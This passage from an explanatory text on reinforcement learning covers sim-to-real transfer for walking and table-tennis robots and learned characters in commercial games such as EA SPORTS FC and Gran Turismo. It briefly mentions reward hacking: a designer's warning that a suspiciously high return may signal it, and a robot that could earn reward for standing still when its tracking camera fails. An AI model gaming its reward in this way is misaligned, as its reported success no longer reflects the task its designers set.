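With the wider range, training favours the careful walk. If the real floor has a coefficient of 0.8, the robot walks 0.4 metres per second slower than it needs to. Training favours the brisk walk with the narrower range, even though that walk falls on one floor in six, because the objective is an average and does not protect against the worst case.

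Memory can reduce this drawback, because a policy that remembers recent steps can start carefully and speed up if the robot's feet grip. Partly for this reason, designers often give the policy a recurrent network, which summarises past observations.

#### Humanoid walking in 15 minutes

Randomisation also makes the task harder to learn, so training a humanoid used to take hours. In December 2025, Seo and colleagues reported training two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, to follow walking commands in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Their simulator varied the robots' masses, the friction, the delay and the strength of the joint controllers, and included both flat and rough ground. It pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. Their SAC variant worked under the frequent pushes, while PPO had difficulty. One command in five was to stand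 still, to keep the robots from learning to step constantly on the spot.

Short training runs matter because transfer usually takes several attempts. Engineers run a policy on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again.

Seo's team ran trained policies on both real robots. A real G1 also completed a dance lasting more than two minutes, but that policy was trained on four graphics processors and is not part of the 15-minute result. The learning curves measure how well simulated robots followed commands, and the paper gives no success rate for the real ones. Fifteen minutes is therefore enough to train a policy that can run on hardware, but the paper does not establish how often the robot would fall in a month of use.

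### Measuring the motors

Randomisation works best when its range is centred on an accurate simulator. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had serious trouble transferring their policy until they replaced the simulator's ideal motors with a model based on measurements. They recorded the Go1's joints while a policy controlled the robot, then trained a small neural network to predict each motor's torque from its recent positions and speeds. During the final training run, which took about three hours, this network converted the policy's commands into torques on the simulated joints.

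The resulting policy walked over gravel, sand and slopes and reached 2.0 metres per second. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, which let the robot's feet slip during the more demanding commands. It also recovered from three increasingly hard kicks without falling completely, although three kicks are too few to estimate a fall rate. A practical drawback of the method is that the designer needs a policy or controller that already moves the robot well enough to collect useful recordings.

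Table tennis requires a more accurate model. Mukai and colleagues wanted the simulated racket to be within 0.4 centimetres of the real one, a tenth of the ball's diameter. To set the limit for its angle, they imagined a shot from 2 metres behind the net and 0.3 metres above the table, and asked what error would move the landing point by 10 centimetres near the far edge:

arctan(0.3 / 3.27) − arctan(0.3 / 3.37) ≈ 0.003 radians

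This is less than a fifth of a degree. The team fitted a separate model to each joint that included the joint's delay, and put these models into the simulator.

Treating the joints separately was reasonable because Ace has powerful position controllers and gear ratios of up to 80 to 1, which largely isolate each motor from the movement of the others. But high gear ratios don't always make transfer easier. The full-size humanoid TOCABI has 100-to-1 gears, and their friction and flexing make the torque that reaches its legs harder to predict, which matters more for a robot whose balance depends on the forces under its feet.

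### Adding torques that no parameter can produce

A designer can randomise only the parameters that the simulator provides. If the simulator has no setting for flexible gears, no choice of friction or mass will reproduce them exactly. The March 2026 version of *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* offers a way round this limit.

The method starts from the fact that a change in a simulator parameter has the same effect on the robot's motion as an extra torque. For example, making a leg heavier is equivalent to keeping its mass the same and adding a torque that resists its acceleration and pulls it down. (For a walking robot, the equivalent change can also include a force on the body.) Domain randomisation therefore amounts to

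total torque = requested torque + e(s, p)

where the error e depends on the robot's state s and the chosen parameters p. The simulator's equations restrict the errors that e can represent.

The researchers replaced e with a small neural network, which they never trained but gave new random weights at the start of each episode. It took the simulated state as input and applied extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint and extra forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. Within an episode, the same state always produced the same error, as a fault in a real gearbox might. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots had no such error, so that the policy could still learn a normal gait.

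The researchers trained TOCABI, a 1.8-metre robot weighing about 100 kilograms, separately with this method, with ordinary domain randomisation, and with random forces that did not depend on the robot's state. All three methods also randomised delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The table shows how many of 2,048 simulated robots completed a 20-second walk, and what happened when the real robot crossed a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

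| Training method | Usual ranges | Wider ranges | Real gym mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 94.1% | 89.5% | every policy fell |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% | some policies failed |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% | every policy crossed |

The conditions in the first column favour the randomised policies over the new method, because the randomised policies trained in them. Another simulated test added springs to the joints, which none of the policies had trained with. At a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, the randomised policies made no progress, while those trained with state-dependent torques averaged 0.36 metres per second.

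On the ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods worked about equally well on the real robot, and domain randomisation gave the most accurate turning. The advantage appeared when conditions differed from anything the simulator had varied. Training on soft simulated ground might also have helped the randomised policies on the mat, but many simulators can't change the softness of contact during training. The hardware test covers one robot, one mat and a few training runs.

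### Extra information for the critic

Randomisation makes returns harder for the critic to predict. Suppose a policy earns a return of 100 on a grippy floor and 40 on a slippery one, and the two are equally common. A critic that can't identify the floor predicts 70. An ordinary action on the slippery floor then scores 30 points below the prediction, so training wrongly discourages it. If the critic receives the friction coefficient, it predicts 40 on the slippery floor, and training no longer discourages the action.

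TOCABI's policy received only what the real robot could measure. The critic does not run on the robot, so it could also receive the exact torques that the random network added and the height of the surrounding ground.

Ace uses the same arrangement, which researchers call a *privileged critic*. Its critic had perfect information about the simulated match, while the policy worked from realistic sensor readings. With this help, the policy learned to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, doubted the approach would work on a physical robot until he saw the results.

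### Correcting the simulator with real data

Ace's developers also used match data to improve the simulator's physics, since better training can't remove every error in the simulator. More accurate cameras gave them cleaner measurements of the ball, which let them model its flight and spin more precisely. A policy trained on the improved model played better, so opponents hit faster and with more spin. Those shots provided data in conditions the earlier model had never covered.

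This is how the team discovered the error in air resistance, which had been hard to notice in slower rallies. In April 2026, Sony AI was still trying to remove the mismatch on extreme smashes. A simulator that is accurate for the data used to build it can still be wrong for the faster play that a better policy makes possible.

The developers also changed the robot. They used recorded matches to predict how close each motor came to its maximum torque, and fitted larger motors to two arm joints. According to their model, the smallest torque reserve in one of these joints rose from 6% to 54% of the available torque. A motor with torque to spare is more likely to move as the simulator predicts.

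Ace's policy ran on the physical robot without further training there. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* gives the match results from April 2025. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* covers the December matches, and Mukai and colleagues give the results from spring 2026.

| Date | Opponents | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | five elite players | 3 of 5 |
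| April 2025 | two professionals | 0 of 2 |
| December 2025 | two elite players and two professionals | 3 of 4 |
| Spring 2026 | nine professionals | 8 of 9 |

Sony organised the matches, but licensed umpires refereed the April 2025 games. The results are strong evidence that a policy trained only in simulation can control a very fast robot. They don't show how much each remedy contributed, because Sony changed several parts of the system between matches.

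### Learning on the robot itself

Training on the robot avoids simulator errors, but a robot produces data slowly. At 10 samples a second, 5 million samples take about 139 hours of continuous running. Algorithms that reuse data can need much less of it. Tsuruhara and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a variant of SAC taught a real four-legged robot to walk from scratch in 20 minutes.

A robot can need even less data if it starts with a trained policy and changes only a small part of it. Tsuruhara's team did this after putting human shoes on the Go2, which altered its feet, weight and grip. They froze the original network, which has about 190,000 weights, and trained 5,560 new ones around it. Most of these adjusted the network's last hidden layer:

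h′ = (1 + 0.5 × tanh(a)) × h + 0.5 × tanh(b)

Here h is one of the signals inside the frozen network, and a small new network calculates a and b from the robot's observations. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the adjustment can multiply a signal by 0.5 to 1.5 and shift it by up to 0.5. A second adjustment, the same in every situation, corrects the final joint commands. Both adjustments start with no effect, so the robot begins by following the original policy with the usual exploration noise.

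The robot collected 30,000 time steps at 50 a second, which is ten minutes of walking. The reward covered only forward, sideways and turning speeds. When the team kept the original penalties for posture and smoothness, the policy tended to stand still or walk too cautiously.

When commanded to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second, the real robot reached 0.10 with shoes and no further training. After training, it reached 0.25. It had reached only 0.15 without shoes, so the training probably also corrected some of the original sim-to-real gap. The published hardware measurements cover only this command. In simulation, across 24 combinations of speed and direction, the shoes cut the robot's average speed to 67% of its barefoot level, and training restored it to 93.5%.

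#### Resets, wear and safety

Falls slow training on a real robot because someone has to lift it back onto its feet. If each reset takes 30 seconds, 40 falls add 20 minutes to a ten-minute training run. Tsuruhara and colleagues had no automatic reset, and they say their method is not yet practical for shoes that cause frequent falls. In simulation, four more awkward kinds of footwear made the untrained robot fall in 55% of tests. Possible solutions include a separate policy for standing up and a tether that catches the robot.

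The robot also has to stay within a safe area. Tsuruhara's software commanded the robot to walk towards random points inside a rectangle of 3 by 2 metres. An operator could stop it with a wireless button, but never had to. The same paper describes a 2025 project that used a robot arm to protect a humanoid during training. Ace's early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses, and the rules still keep players away from the robot's side of the table.

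Wear limits how roughly a robot can explore. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalised hard footfalls in simulation partly to protect the real Go1. Ace's developers calculated that plastic gears would make one joint lighter, but kept steel because they doubted that plastic would last. A gearbox also behaves differently as it wears, so a policy that transferred well may need correction later.

#### Keeping score without a simulator

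A physical robot's exact state is not available, so the designer must compute the reward from sensor readings. The Go2 carried a tracking camera that estimated its speed and a motion sensor that measured how fast it turned. If such a camera loses track of its surroundings, the robot can receive a high reward for standing still, so the designer should check the estimates against an independent measurement.

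Success is harder to detect when a robot handles objects. A person can label each attempt, or a network can learn to recognise success in camera images, but even a fairly accurate detector can mislead a policy early in training. Suppose the robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the detector recognises 95% of successes but also accepts 5% of failures. Of every 10,000 attempts, it correctly accepts 475 and wrongly accepts another 475, so half of the rewards go to failures. Asking a person to confirm each apparent success would remove most of these errors while successes are still rare.

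A person can also take control when an attempt is about to fail. The robot then records how the person completes the task, and an algorithm with a replay buffer can reuse that data many times. This reduces the exploration the robot needs and prevents some damage, but it requires an operator who can do the task by remote control. To measure the robot's own success rate, the designer must count every attempt that needed help as a failure.

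### What transfers reliably

Walking on firm ground now transfers well for robots with good simulators. The Go1, G1, T1 and TOCABI all walked using policies that had no further training on hardware, and the choice of training method made little difference for TOCABI on a laboratory floor. Policies that copy recorded human movements can also transfer. Seo's G1 danced, lifted boxes and pushed them, although these were demonstrations without a published success rate.

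Transfer is much less reliable when the robot or the ground changes in a way that training did not cover. TOCABI fell on a soft mat under every randomised policy, and ordinary shoes cut the Go2's backward speed by a third. Some terrain is impassable with a given robot body, whatever the policy. On a surface with open slots, the barefoot Go2 got a foot stuck in a gap, but it crossed with shoes and an adapted policy.

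Ace shows that fast, precise contact can also transfer, but this took five years of work on cameras, motors and ball physics for one sport with a standard ball and table. Household objects are not standardized, so the simulation needs the weight, friction and softness of each one, and any of these can be wrong.

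## Putting a learned character into a game

A game character usually trains in the same game that players will buy, so its behavior doesn't have to transfer from a simulator to a physical robot. The difficulty is that players may find a highly capable character dull, unfair or easy to trick.

### Why a strong player can be a poor character

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) built *DeepCrawl*, a turn-based dungeon game for phones in which learned policies control every enemy. Early on, they found it fairly easy to train unbeatable enemies, and these were no fun to fight. They wanted enemies that seemed intelligent but made mistakes.

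Two choices kept the enemies beatable. In training, they fought an opponent that moved at random, so they met every kind of move but never a skilful player. In the finished game, each enemy samples its action from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, which causes occasional mistakes and keeps it from getting stuck in a loop. On a scale from 1 to 7, players gave an average of 6.2 for whether the enemies followed a strategy and 5.5 for whether they themselves felt able to finish the game.

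Adding randomness makes a character weaker, but it doesn't let the designer choose which mistakes the character makes. If two goalkeepers concede the same number of goals, a reward based on goals scores them equally, even if one looks human because it comes out too early and the other looks broken because it twitches on the goal line.

### What developers said in 2020

For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who created game characters: seven at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The lab staff had experience with machine learning but were building demonstrations rather than products for sale.

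Seven of the 17 stressed the designer's control over a character. One designer could change little more than the order of a behaviour tree's blocks without an engineer's help. Reinforcement learning made control even less direct, because a designer had to set a goal, train the agent, watch the result and adjust the settings for another run. Each round took days.

Two engineers found it harder to create a good opponent for a beginner than for an expert. An enemy in a story campaign can fire slow projectiles that are easy to dodge, but slow projectiles would look wrong coming from a bot that replaces a human player, so developers make the bot's aim less accurate instead.

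Players also need to understand what a character is about to do. In many shooters, enemies are meant to be killed while still seeming believable, so the player must be able to anticipate their moves. Developers often add short spoken lines, called barks, to announce a character's intentions. Training a policy only to win does not reward it for making its next move clear to the player.

Developers also had practical complaints. One engineer's game produced five samples a second, so a million samples would take more than two days. Another developer had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or 125 microseconds each. Training graphs didn't show whether a character was enjoyable, though one designer considered "Is it fun?" the most important test. Another designer said a suspiciously high return could mean reward hacking.

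This was a small group, recruited through personal contacts, but Electronic Arts (EA) researchers listed many of the same needs in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). They wanted agents that train quickly, fit into existing systems, need little compute to run and are easy to correct. They also wanted the agents to behave believably, even if they are not the strongest players. The researchers tried to meet these needs in two commercial games.

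### The goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC

In EA SPORTS FC 25, a state machine controls the goalkeeper. One state handles saves and another handles positioning, with smaller states for situations such as closing the angle on a striker. Players could see the sudden switches between states, and the code had become hard to maintain. The researchers replaced only the positioning state with a learned policy, which chooses where the goalkeeper should stand and how urgently to move there. The existing code still handles saves.

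An agent rewarded only for saves would not have played like a human goalkeeper. Because it never gets tired, it could stop more shots by moving constantly. In early experiments, Sestini and colleagues found it relatively easy to train an agent that beat the old goalkeeper, but its movements were erratic. With advice from a professional goalkeeper, they wrote a reward function that combined a reward for saves, a smaller one for staying near the line from the ball to the centre of the goal, and penalties for jerky movement.

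#### From four days to one night

EA wanted a developer to be able to start a training run in the evening and have a new agent the next morning, but standard SAC was too slow. Three changes cut the training time to about 12 hours.

One approach was to train the goalkeeper agent on short scenarios, since a full match gives a goalkeeper little to do. The first phase had 11 scenarios, including a ball rolling slowly away from the goal and a single unskilled striker. The second had 18, including corner kicks, and the third had 25, ranging up to seven expert attackers against seven weak defenders. The agent moved to the next phase when it succeeded 90% of the time, and each new phase kept some old scenarios.

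The second change was to train the new goalkeeper partly on recordings of the old one. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes in each phase and took half of every training batch from them. They dropped the recordings after the first network reset in each phase so that the new goalkeeper could surpass the old one. Without the recordings, the agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed about as well.

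The third change was to combine more frequent updates with periodic resets of the networks, so that the agent learned more from each sample.

The finished policy also had to run on a home console. The game allowed 200 microseconds to collect the observations, run the network and return an action. A network with about 300,000 weights took 170 microseconds on the slowest set-up the researchers tested.

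#### Measuring the improvement

| Test | Learned positioning | Hand-written positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the last phase's training scenarios | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| Success against 2,000 varied shots | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Expert-written tests passed, out of 344 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Saves against an experienced human player | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Goals conceded to the same player | 25.3% | 29.1% |

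Sestini and colleagues consider the second row the fairest comparison, because the new agent had practised the scenarios in the first row and most of the expert tests were designed around the old goalkeeper. EA describes the result as a 10% higher save rate. In the shot test, the difference is about 8 percentage points, or 12% of the old rate.

The last two rows come from 400 short games in which the player did not know which goalkeeper was in goal. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, even if each goalkeeper had played all 400 games. The player found the new goalkeeper's movement much more realistic, but this is one person's opinion. The researchers say the agent still moved less smoothly than the hand-written goalkeeper.

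#### What reached players

The experiments used FC 25, but players received the learned positioning in FC 26 in September 2025. Sabatino, Navarro and Caleffi (2025), in *Pitch Notes*, explain that it runs only on PCs and newer consoles, only in certain situations, and never during a save or catch. EA (2026) repeats the 10% figure for the finished game but gives no save rates from players' matches.

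### Soldiers in Battlefield 6

The researchers wanted soldiers in Battlefield 6 to move less rigidly between two points. The learned policy replaced one movement action in the behaviour tree, and hand-written code still controlled the rest, including aiming and shooting. The reward increased as the soldier approached its destination and included a penalty for collisions.

Collecting observations took more computing time than running the network. To save time, the researchers gave the policy an *occupancy map*, a grid of 50 by 50 squares centred on the soldier. Each square is marked as ground, obstacle, soldier or destination. The game computes obstacle positions at startup, so producing a local map takes about half as long as tracing lines outwards to detect obstacles.

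However, the map leaves out multiple floors in a building, uneven ground, moving obstacles and walls that players have destroyed. These omissions are serious in a game where players can blow up much of the scenery.

To test the policy alongside the other systems, the researchers ran 20 duels between a soldier with learned movement and a fully hand-written one. The learned soldier won 11. This shows that the parts work together, but with so few duels, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The researchers judged the learned movement more natural based on examples of the soldiers' paths, and did not have players compare them. They present the soldiers as a research experiment and do not report that the policy was part of the released game.

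### Gran Turismo Sophy as a product

Sophy reached players about a year after the paper on its races against champions. The table shows Sony AI's account of Sophy's development in Gran Turismo 7.

| Release | What players could do |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Race Sophy on four circuits for a limited time |
| Version 2.0, November 2023 | Race it as a permanent feature, with over 340 cars and nine tracks |
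| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Set up custom races on 19 tracks, with over 500 cars supported |
| Version 3.0, December 2025 | Enter 50 new races, including 24-hour events, in a paid add-on for the PlayStation 5 |

#### Hundreds of cars

With 300 cars and nine types of dry tyre, Sophy had to handle 2,700 combinations, so it needed information about its car and tyres. The developers used SHAP analysis, which estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output, to find out which facts about a car mattered. The drivetrain, which determines which wheels receive power, was one of the most useful. The car's weight predicted its behaviour in a race poorly.

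The developers also changed the network so that a separate part of it processes a car's fixed properties, which are combined with the changing race conditions only later. This lets the agent learn what all races have in common before it adjusts for a particular car. The developers ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once to check new versions in time for each release.

#### Players of ordinary skill

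The 2021 agent was built to beat champions, so most players would soon have fallen far behind it. Sony AI (2025) says it trained later versions to race with more sportsmanship, finesse and "temperament", so that people of all levels would enjoy the races. It does not explain how the reward changed or report how often ordinary players win.

Version 2.1 also lets players choose Sophy's car, modify its parts and tuning, and set how fast it uses tyres and fuel. A player who wants an easier race can give Sophy a slower car, which changes the difficulty without retraining the policy. In its July 2026 history, Sony AI still hoped to offer performance levels personalised for each player.

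### Combining learned and hand-written control

The goalkeeper, the soldiers and the walking machines in ARC Raiders each use learning for one part of a larger hand-written system. Sophy's policy drives the entire car. An intermediate approach is to use a behaviour tree, which can choose among several learned skills.

*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (Liu, Cann and colleagues, 2025) tests a behavior tree that chooses among learned skills in a small third-person shooter inspired by the enemies in The Last of Us. The tree checks the character's health, its ammunition, the distance to its opponent and whether it can see that opponent, then chooses one of five skills: fleeing, searching, fighting, hiding or collecting ammunition. The researchers trained each skill separately with PPO and a simple reward. Hiding, for example, earned 0.001 per step and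 lost 1 if the opponent saw the character. The five skills took 30 million training steps in total.

They compared this hybrid with a tree whose skills were all hand-written, and with a single network that learned the whole game through a curriculum of 40 million steps. Without the curriculum, a single network learned almost nothing. The table shows the results against an aggressive hand-written opponent that had advantages such as unlimited ammunition.

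| | Hand-written tree | Tree with learned skills | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights won | 59% | 53% | 41% |
| Average damage dealt | 170 | 150 | 138 |
| Average length of fight, in steps | 1,840 | 3,969 | 3,837 |
| Frames per second with one character | 262 | 211 | 216 |
| Frames per second with ten characters | 156 | 101 | 116 |

The hybrid won more often than the single network, so dividing the task helped. But the hand-written tree won the most fights and ran the fastest. Controlling ten on-screen characters took about 1.1 milliseconds per frame with the hand-written tree and 4.6 with the hybrid. A game that runs at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds to do all the work for each frame. The researchers had not yet optimised the networks, for example by processing several characters together.

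The case for learned skills therefore depends on how the characters feel to play against, but no players compared the three versions. Liu and colleagues note that the hybrid's fights varied more in length and suggest this means more variety. Long fights could also mean that the characters were slow to finish.

Dividing control between skills creates a problem when one takes over from another. Each skill learns from the starting situations in its own training, but in the game it begins wherever the previous skill stopped. Liu's fighting skill, for example, trained with both characters fixed in place, while in the game both can move. Training the skills together inside the tree might help, but EA's researchers still regard joint training and smooth handovers as open problems.

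A tree can also switch back and forth if a measurement hovers around a threshold. Conditions with some memory reduce this switching. For instance, Liu's tree checks whether the character's health is low or has recently been low.

Developers can also leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its actions as it runs. Sony AI's Residual-MPPI adds short-term planning to Sophy's policy, for example to make it drive more cautiously. It needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for a method that trained a correction with SAC. However, the planner needs computing time during play, and Sony AI presents the method as research, not as part of the released game.

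### When players exploit the agent

After release, players look for weaknesses in a learned character, much as a reward-hacking agent finds a weakness in the game or its reward. If the trained policy no longer learns, the same trick will keep working, and players can share it online.

Testing before release is unlikely to find every such weakness. Suppose one kind of shot almost always beats the goalkeeper but comes up by chance only once in 100,000 shots. A test of 2,000 shots has a 2% chance of including it. If a million players take ten shots each, it will come up about 100 times. Once someone notices the pattern, players can set up the shot deliberately.

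Hand-written characters have the same problem. One developer told Jacob and colleagues about a giant monster on a map designed for small creatures. When players hid where it couldn't reach them, it stood still. The developers added a script that made the monster move away to lure the player out, then return to its normal behaviour.

#### Finding the weakness

Studios learn about exploits from player complaints and gameplay records. In October 2025, FC 26 players reported that defenders left too much space at kick-offs, which led to too many goals. According to EA's *October Feedback Update* (2025), a first patch made the defending team stand closer together for a short time after kick-off. Players still found it too easy to score, so EA planned tighter marking for the next update. EA does not describe this defensive positioning as a learned system.

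In December, EA's *FC 26 Holiday Update* (2025) addressed a problem with goalkeepers, who sometimes reacted badly to first-time shots, which a player takes without controlling the ball first. Players had complained, and EA's data showed the same weakness. The announcement does not say whether the learned positioning caused the problem or whether EA retrained it.

Changing the rules of the game can be quicker than changing the character. The same update greatly slowed goalkeepers when players moved them by hand, because the movement looked unrealistic and EA did not want players to rely on it too much. But a rule like this also affects players who never used the exploit.

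#### Patching a learned character

For the goalkeeper, EA's researchers turn the weakness into a new training scenario. They train fresh networks on it, mixing in earlier experience to limit forgetting. A correction takes two to four hours, compared with three to six in the earlier paper, and so falls within the four-hour limit they set for responding to exploits.

The scenario also becomes a permanent test. Whenever testers find a problem, they record the players' starting positions and speeds and write a condition for success, such as moving towards the threatened post. The collection grew to 344 tests this way. Running all of them after each correction shows whether an old fault has returned.

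That can happen because the network partly forgets earlier corrections, as the goalkeeper did when the researchers repaired three weak scenarios in turn. Each further patch therefore helps less, and after many patches it may be safest to retrain on all the scenarios together.

Some weaknesses remain after retraining. In the third scenario, the goalkeeper's success rate rose from 0% to only 14%, which the researchers believe is close to the best possible. If players could create that situation at will, the designers would have to make it harder to reach or cover it with a hand-written rule.

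Keeping the learned part small makes it easier to repair. If one policy controls only a goalkeeper's positioning, developers can retrain it without changing how the goalkeeper dives or catches, and they can switch it off in situations where the old code works better.
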